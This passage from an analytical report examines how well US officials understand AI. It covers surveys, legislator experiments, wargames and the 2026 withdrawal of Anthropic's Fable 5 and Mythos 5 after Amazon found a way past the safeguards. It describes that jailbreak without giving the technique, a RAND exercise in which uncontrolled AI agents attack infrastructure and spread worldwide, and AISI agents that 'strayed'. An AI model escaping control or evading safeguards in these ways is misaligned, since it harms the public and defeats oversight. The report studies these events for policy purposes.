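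Specialists in most fields think their colleagues neglect the field. A survey of 111 pandemic experts would probably also find that they think officials underestimate pandemics. But AI specialists are best placed to notice when a colleague misunderstands AI, since a general who knows little about it cannot judge how much other generals know. Their answers are most reliable on things they have seen for themselves, such as how few technical people work in an office or how much it depends on a vendor, and less reliable on what the whole national security establishment believes.

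Some of the complaints can be compared with other records:

- The complaint about expertise fits the empty posts in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI.
- One respondent wrote that the government has "no independent capacity for evaluation". Taken literally this is wrong, because CAISI evaluates models. The respondent may have meant military systems, or may have thought CAISI too small to count.
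- The claim that officials underestimate the pace is harder to check, because few officials publish forecasts that anyone could score later. But the speed at which models beat Zero Energy surprised even AISI, and it probably surprised most generalists too.

The IST survey did contain one accidental test of skill. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AGI arriving, and did the same for still more advanced AI. These years have to run in order, because an event can't have a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2032 but only a 10 per cent chance by 2035. Seventeen people, about 15 per cent of the sample, gave forecasts that contradicted themselves in this or a similar way. Another two gave the years in exactly reverse order, probably because they misread the labels. Some of the 17 may also have misread the form, but the errors still matter because the respondents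 work on AI risk and many official judgements about AI dangers depend on probabilities.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its support may help explain why the survey has so many questions about catastrophe and loss of control. The answers show less sign of bias, since nearly a third of respondents leaned towards speed.

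The way people presented the results is a bigger problem. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both relevant questions, and about 34 of them, or 31 per cent of the whole sample, fit this description. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes several speakers from the launch event, including the survey's lead author, who said that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". At least half of them gave that a probability of 33 per cent or less.

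Another speaker said that 70 per cent of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. The actual figure was 33 per cent, or about eight of the 25 respondents who took the section on chemical and biological weapons. A further 37 per cent expected this to happen within two to three years. Officials who learn about the survey from a briefing could easily get the wrong numbers.

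### Who uses AI in Washington

Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. About six in ten used AI at least once a day (69 per cent of Republicans and 57 per cent of Democrats). They most often used it for background research (42 per cent) and for writing and editing (40 per cent).

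These figures measure use and people's own impressions of what influences them, not knowledge. Axios gives no sampling method, so it is hard to know whom the 2,060 people represent. The 27 per cent figure raises a question about independence, because an official who asks a chatbot about AI regulation is relying partly on a product of the industry being regulated. Penta's figures do not show how often that happens.

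More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told reporters that they never or rarely use AI (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". James Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it either. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that decides federal spending, including CAISI's, said she needed a "primer on AI".

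The two results are compatible. Congress has 535 voting members. Even if all of them had answered Penta's survey, they would have made up only about a quarter of the sample, so most of the daily users must be staff or officials. The politicians in the article were not a random sample, and some of their colleagues use AI constantly. Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

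Politicians disagree about whether people who oversee AI need to use it. One House Democrat thought they should use it regularly. Frank Pallone, another Democrat, replied through a spokesperson that nobody has to take heroin to know that it needs regulating. He has a point, because someone who drafts memos with a chatbot every day learns almost nothing about whether a stronger model could break into a power company's computers.

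But people who have seen only weak AI may badly misjudge more capable systems. Senator Tim Kaine, who had read a lot about AI, told Otterbein and colleagues that the only use he was really familiar with was a tool that summarises email chains, often wrongly. An official who relied on that kind of experience alone would find AISI's cyber results hard to believe.

### Earlier surveys of local officials, and other measures

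In an earlier survey, from October 2020, the polling organisation CivicPulse questioned 690 American local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021). Unlike IST's survey, this one was weighted to represent the wider group of officials. Those who reported more experience with AI were more supportive of using it, even for military surveillance. The study measured attitudes and use. Its questions about experience can reveal little about knowledge, because officials scored higher if they used services like Netflix or Pandora, which recommend films or music with algorithms.

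*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also uses CivicPulse data, from surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Of these officials, 52 per cent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30 per cent felt adequately informed. These figures are self-assessments, collected alongside questions about attitudes. Both surveys predate the models that alarmed governments in 2026, the later one by three years.

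Some local officials run services that attackers may target, although they do not judge threats to the whole country. One respondent to the IST survey thought under-resourced operators of water, rural power and municipal systems were the targets at highest risk. If the people responsible for those systems still feel as uninformed as they did in 2023, that is itself a security problem.

Other researchers looked at officials' careers instead of asking them about themselves. Shields and Eje (2026), in *Report Release*, describe a database of everyone in US state legislatures with a background in science, technology or health care. They concluded that very few state legislators have a background in AI. Boasting and modesty can't distort this measure, but it reflects training rather than current knowledge. For example, a lawyer with a good adviser may understand a particular danger better than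 a legislator who wrote software in the 1990s.

Surveys of civil servants' skills mostly ask organisations which skills they lack. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023, and about 70 per cent described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Such answers help in planning recruitment and training, but they are organisations' opinions of their own workforces. A body may also have enough people to adopt AI tools but nobody who could assess an AI danger.

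| People studied | Period | Number | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners | 2026 | 111 | Attitudes, with self-reported use and familiarity |
| US federal policymakers and staff | 2026 | 2,060 | Use |
| Members of Congress and governors | 2026 | More than 24 | Use |
| US local officials | 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | Attitudes and self-assessment |
| US local officials | 2020 | 690 | Attitudes and use |
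| US state legislators | 2024–25 | All state legislatures | Professional background |

### Do people know how much they know about AI?

People do not always judge their own knowledge accurately. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compares teachers' ratings of themselves on 15 statements, such as being able to tell AI devices from others, with their answers to 25 objective questions about realistic situations at work. The self-ratings did not match the test results well. Teachers are not security officials, but there is no obvious reason why officials would judge themselves better. Some of the local officials who felt uninformed (52 per cent) or informed (30 per cent) may therefore have misjudged how much they knew.

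*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes the closest thing to an exception among government personnel, a test apparently taken by trainees in a US Navy programme. The test was meant to measure how well people without an IT background could use AI tools at work, make informed decisions with them and deal with problems. Judging whether a model threatens national security is a different task, and trainees do not do it. A government may have tested its senior officials privately.

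Politicians have taken factual tests on other subjects. The Royal Statistical Society had 101 British members of parliament tested on statistics in the winter of 2021–22, as Masters describes in *Behind the numbers*. Of these, 52 per cent correctly said that the chance of two heads from two tosses of a fair coin is 25 per cent. In a similar survey of 97 MPs in 2011, 40 per cent got this right.

MPs also answered a harder question that is more relevant to AI. They read that a test for a virus gives a false positive to one in 1,000 people who do not have the virus, and had to say how likely someone who tests positive is to have it. The right answer was that there was not enough information, because the likelihood also depends on how common the virus is and how often the test misses it. Sixteen per cent of MPs chose this answer, about the share expected if they had picked at random from the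 six options.

A minister told that a test has flagged an AI model as dangerous faces the same problem. In the invented example near the beginning, a flagged model was still more likely to be safe than dangerous. Even an official who knows a lot about AI could misread such a result.

### Overconfidence among security officials

A much larger study of national security officials is the best model for a test of AI knowledge, though it was not designed to test that. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each of them estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

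When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were roughly as overconfident as 775 people recruited outside government who took one of the same surveys.

Friedman scored the officials by the squared difference between their estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. An official who gives a true statement a 90 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and one who gives a false statement the same chance scores 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

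Overconfidence can make these scores much worse. If statements given a 90 per cent chance are true 57 per cent of the time, the average score on them is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Officials with the same knowledge who had answered 57 per cent would have averaged about 0.25. Across all the questions, the average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to everything. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge to their scores.

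More certain officials also tended to be less accurate, so an official's confidence that AI is overhyped, or that colleagues are heading for disaster without noticing, is not a reason to believe the claim. This problem can be partly corrected. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower scores are better).

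Friedman also found that officials are too ready to believe statements put to them. Half the participants might estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 questions they added up to 110. The same bias may have raised IST's median of 33 per cent for AI operating outside human control, though the effect would be small compared with the spread from 15 to 75 per cent. IST could have measured it by asking half its respondents for the chance that AI would stay under control.

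### What a factual test on AI would ask

Short tests of AI knowledge already exist for the general public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public attitudes, used three factual questions whose correct answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right counted as having high knowledge. These questions may separate people who follow the news from those who don't, but an official could answer them all without knowing anything about what models can do or how they are tested.

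A test for officials could use statements like these, with a probability for each:

| Statement | Correct answer in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A model has taken over AISI's hardest test network without human help | True | What models can do |
| Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards | True | How dangerous abilities spread |
| CAISI can order a developer to hand over a model for testing | False | What the government can do |
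| A red team that finds nothing dangerous has shown that a model is safe | False | What tests prove |
| Programmers write the rules an AI model uses to recognise a missile launcher | False | How the technology works |

The first statement would identify officials whose knowledge is out of date, because anyone who last read about AI in the spring of 2026 would probably get it wrong. But testers would have to rewrite such questions every few months, and could not easily compare scores from one year to the next. The last two statements would stay usable for longer. The test should also include a problem like the one about the virus, with an AI model in place of the patient, and give half the officials reversed versions of some statements.

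AI researchers should take the test first, so that questions they disagree on can be removed. Questions about loss of control within ten years would have to be dropped, because nobody knows the answer yet. Members of the public should take the test too. If officials did no better than the public, that would be much stronger evidence of a problem than anything in the IST survey.

Testers would also need a way to include officials who have no interest in AI. Four military education programmes made Friedman's surveys part of their core courses in return for feedback to each participant. In most groups, more than 90 per cent of the officials took part. Running the survey, processing the data and sending the feedback took about 20 minutes for each group, so the time required is unlikely to be the reason that nobody has published such a test on AI. Elected politicians would be harder to recruit,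 because an opponent could use a leaked score in an advertisement.

A minister who scores badly on such a test but listens to a good scientific adviser may make better decisions than one who scores well but takes no advice. Testers should therefore also test the advisers and the officials who write the briefings, and ask the minister which of them has the final say on technical questions.

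## Experiments and crisis exercises with officials and legislators

In crisis exercises, officials facing a simulated AI emergency usually could not tell what had caused it or how dangerous the model was, and they had no independent way to find out. Field experiments on American state legislators are older and less directly about security. In 2021 legislators showed as much interest in expert information about AI as in stories about it, and in 2020 they answered letters written by a language model almost as often as letters written by people. Unlike surveys, these studies let researchers observe behaviour, though sometimes the only behaviour they observed was clicking on a link.

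### Stories and expert information

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment that Schiff and Schiff ran in late 2021 with a non-partisan AI think tank. They sent one of six versions of an email, chosen at random, to each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some versions contained a story, for example about the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others contained neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control version had only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

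The researchers then recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control email, and expert information did about as well. This is a relative increase, so if 2 per cent of legislators had responded to the control email, 2.6 per cent would have responded to the one with a story. It made no difference whether a message was about economics and geopolitics or about ethics and social effects.

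This is mildly good news for experts, since plain facts did not put legislators off. But the story of a single arrest attracted as much interest as a fact sheet, and probably would have whether or not the case was typical. A click is also a very weak sign of willingness, because it takes a second, an assistant may have made it, and it does not show that anyone learned something or voted differently.

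Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more than those that meet for only a month a year. Schiff and Schiff did not assign resources at random, so other differences between states may explain some of this. Still, a legislator who ignores an expert may simply have nobody to read the email. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators now hear about AI often and might respond differently to an email about it.

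### Letters from a language model

A foreign state or a lobby could use a language model to invent thousands of worried constituents and write a different letter from each. Cruder attempts have been easy to catch because they repeated the same text. When an American regulator asked for public comments on internet rules in 2017, only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million it received were unique.

*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would notice that a letter was written by AI. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between letters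 by students and letters by GPT-3.

Legislators replied to 17.3 per cent of the letters written by humans and 15.4 per cent of those written by AI, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The rates were nearly identical for letters on gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate was about four percentage points lower for the AI-written letters.

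Gothamist's headline slightly overstates the result. If the researchers sent equal numbers of each kind of letter and the replies were independent, the overall gap of 1.9 percentage points in reply rates is more than four times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance. The machine-written letters got about 11 per cent fewer replies, so something deterred a few offices from answering. The reason may have been dull writing rather than suspicion, although at least one legislator did become suspicious of a letter that began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father".

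Replies are an imperfect measure of detection. Offices ignored more than 80 per cent of the letters written by humans, so a lack of reply does not mean that staff detected a machine-written letter, and an office that answers all its mail with a standard letter has not necessarily been fooled. But few people outside the field had heard of GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody had warned the offices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether they would notice a new danger unprompted, and mostly they seem not to have noticed.

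Kreps presented the result to the president's science advisers in May 2023, in a talk titled *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*. This was about three years after the experiment, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4.

By 2026 machine-written text was familiar and far more common. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the strain on the lawyers who help Congress draft bills, whose numbers have not grown with the volume of text. Offices that now suspect every letter is machine-written may also start to discount letters from real constituents. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study how awareness of AI-written messages affects political attitudes and communication.

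### A wargame with an AI weapon

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia. These players were closer than state legislators to the people who run national security. They were divided into 48 teams. Each team played the president's advisers in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia vessels were crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts.

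In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how much training its crew had. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

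China's attitude affected what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is striking because governments test weapons to learn, among other things, how accurate they are.

It would be a mistake to lean on it too hard, though.

With about 24 teams in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent in the share of teams choosing some action. No team saw both versions of the weapon, so none could compare them. The weapon's accuracy was also irrelevant to any team that had already decided to keep it switched off.

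Teams were also fairly consistent. Of those that chose aggressive actions in the first move, 94 per cent did so again in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that had first tried to calm things down. Some of the players' advice probably came from their general attitude to using force rather than from the briefing.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models play whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for only nine. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. In 2024, a government could not have learned how its officials would behave by asking a chatbot to play them, though newer models may imitate people better.

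### An attack that nobody could trace

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of shorter exercises called Infinite Potential and publishes reports on them under that title. In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They discuss a crisis, receive worse news and discuss it again. RAND doesn't randomly vary any part of the exercises, so they are better for finding out what questions officials ask than for measuring what changes their minds.

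*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about loss of control of AI, the first in spring 2025. In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through computer systems worldwide for no known reason.

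The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to forestall China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks |

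A president could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help. But players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, which systems were vulnerable, and whether the government could switch those off without shutting down everything else. In the second half, players in all four runs wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could also wreck electronics the country needed for its recovery.

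Many players said that the government would need to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and that the people able to do this mostly work for AI companies. Officials would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. AISI's task was easier when its agents strayed in July 2026, because it was running them itself, but it still took three days to notice.

### Claims that players could not check

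*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether China's goal and the company's claim were technically believable, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly.

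The participants' recommendations reflected their prior worries. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who mainly feared the technology were prepared to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Better technical evidence might not have settled this disagreement, but it could have shown both groups how much time they had.

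*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which the scenario was the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players disagreed about whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. These would be useful against any new virus, so the government could start on them without resolving either dispute.

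The exercises with the most relevant players took place in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the danger.

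The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because no one had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their countries' critical systems were, so they struggled to decide what to protect first.

Because the state had invested in FlowGPT, the exercise tested officials' willingness to act as well as their ability. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that the government had promoted as a national asset. Officials recognised this conflict, but doing so would be harder in a real crisis, with the minister who approved the investment present.

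### Who writes the crisis and who plays it

The designers of these exercises settle much of what happens before play begins. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into" loss of control, and their players learned halfway through that it had happened. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about how likely such a crisis is, or whether officials would recognise one from ambiguous evidence. The European officials' lack of independent evaluation was also partly written into the scenario. AISI, which tests models, helped to develop those exercises and has an obvious interest in the conclusion that governments need to test models. That conclusion may still be right, and the small size of the EU's evaluation team supports it.

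Sometimes the designers' assumptions also determine the consequences of a move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to develop AI, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Experts could reasonably dispute that, so players who remember it as a lesson will have learned the designers' opinion rather than an established fact.

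The players in these exercises are often not the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. In the loss-of-control exercise, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former American officials. All 11 players in the fourth run were, but the third run had just one, alongside two senior and nine junior analysts. Former officials know how such meetings work, but may not know what the intelligence agencies can do today, so some of the abilities they thought were missing may exist in secret. RAND also invited people partly because they had shown an interest in AI, so officials who think the subject is overblown were probably less likely to come.

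Players can also ask for a new analysis unit without cutting anything to pay for it, and they don't have to defend their decisions afterwards, whereas officials had to defend restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026. Governments' readiness to take part is a somewhat better sign of willingness than anything the players say. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. But taking part is still limited evidence of willingness, because a day of an official's time costs much less than a testing institute.

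Rich Girven of RAND says the aim of its series is "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what such exercises can do. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of them, and the total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games*. That is enough runs for something closer to an experiment. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to trace the attack quickly. If RAND gave that ability to a random half of 200 groups, it could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two halves' recommendations. That would show whether officials use the analysis they keep asking for.

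## How the United States decided on the strongest models in 2026

In June 2026 American officials made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models the day after Amazon's chief executive reported a way past the safeguards of one of them. Much like the players in RAND's exercises, the officials had to judge a company's alarming claim within about a day. No public document shows that government analysts had assessed the claim before the withdrawal. CAISI and the NSA seem to have had more influence on when the models came back than on the decision to withdraw them.

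### The response to Mythos and the June order

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to 12 American technology and finance companies, so that they could fix flaws in their software before hackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted American security agencies when it added about 40 more.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not oversee any testing of AI, led the government's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had rarely dealt with AI policy but took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped reopen talks with Anthropic. The warning about Mythos therefore seems to have reached the president's closest staff through the Treasury rather than through CAISI, which was losing its new director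 that month.

The administration found it harder to agree on a general policy. In May Trump scrapped a first executive order because he worried that it would hold back innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition to an order once officials cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. In these accounts, people argued about how long companies should have to wait, not how long a thorough test takes.

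Trump signed the smaller order on 2 June without the usual ceremony, The Next Web reported. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) created a review that covered only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to set it up. A developer could then choose to show the government a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who would use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

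Trump did not require developers to do any of this, and he wrote that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence or advance clearance for new models. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary used a different law to require a licence for two new models.

CISA was one of the agencies due to run the review, but according to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the review because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers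 for money, though using them would take extra time.

### Trust before the shutdown

Officials were already losing confidence in Anthropic before Amazon called. The company had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company named in some news reports said the suspicion was baseless.

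Anthropic cut off the company's access. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without being threatened. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the order may have been largely ready before anyone at Amazon found anything.

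### The shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in the week of its release, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials scheduled for another purpose, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. According to two people familiar with Amazon, he also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every leading model worried him, not only Anthropic's. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called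 officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The evidence for the main events varies in quality:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Company statement |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent what Amazon found | Anonymous sources |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Anonymous source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Commerce requires a licence to provide them to any foreign person | The letter itself, later published by Bloomberg, and a company statement |
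| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic withdraws both models for everyone | Company statement, with the time from press reports |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again | Letter seen by reporters |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Fable 5 | Company statement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Company statement |

The two sides disagree most about what happened on the Friday. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source close to the company denies that it refused, and the company's source for the 1 p.m. call says officials gave no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the problem was minor. An administration official also complained that Anthropic released the model knowing that someone might get past the safeguards. Anthropic had acknowledged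 this risk at the launch, saying that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

The order barred foreigners wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for Americans too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that this was the goal, according to an anonymous official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

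The order's wording barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the model that needed repair, although some of them might have helped fix it. On its face, the order also covered Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

### Who checked Amazon's claim

The government's best public explanation of the decision came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessing the risks was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, because the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

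Kessler spoke on the record, so his testimony is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts. He described which office assesses models, but he did not say that CAISI had assessed Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. CAISI reportedly tested one of the models days before the shutdown, but Bessent heard about the finding only the day before the shutdown, so the test was more likely an ordinary check on a new model than an assessment of the finding.

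An anonymous official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. If those tests came before the letter, the testers had about a day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A government may have good reasons to withhold a secret assessment, but Anthropic needed enough detail to fix the problem.

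Politico listed seven officials who weighed in on the response, according to Transformer. The list includes Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and the national cyber director, but not CAISI's director, Chris Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

Most experts who commented publicly thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so she was not a randomly chosen reader. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes dozens of practitioners who also opposed the controls.

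Anthropic later tested weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of them, one of them Chinese, could produce the same results that Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, but other developers could repeat the test. A government laboratory with access to Amazon's report could also have repeated it, probably within a few days.

### How the models came back

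Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks soon stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently provide. If the accounts are right, some officials either did not understand the technology well or were using the demand as a bargaining position.

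US officials settled for less than a complete fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic's first changes had not satisfied CAISI and the NSA, and that the company then made further ones. This is the clearest sign in the episode that technical analysis changed a decision, but it depends on one anonymous official with an interest in making the process look careful.

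Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This and the official's account could both be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap. But if CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, its view would have weakened the case for an emergency order. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models by then, so outsiders know its opinion only from an unnamed official and from Anthropic, whose safeguards it was assessing.

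In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick gave his reasons for easing the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners and that the talks had made "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had also evaluated "diversion risks", the risks that a controlled product ends up with someone who should not have it. Lutnick did not describe any test or the standard that Anthropic had now met.

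The government gained some access from the dispute. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and provide a significant amount of computing time for government tests. This would help a small institute like CAISI a great deal, but it would also make CAISI more dependent on a company it has to judge, because it would have to ask Anthropic for more computing time if it ran out.

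### Emergency, quarrel or missing procedure

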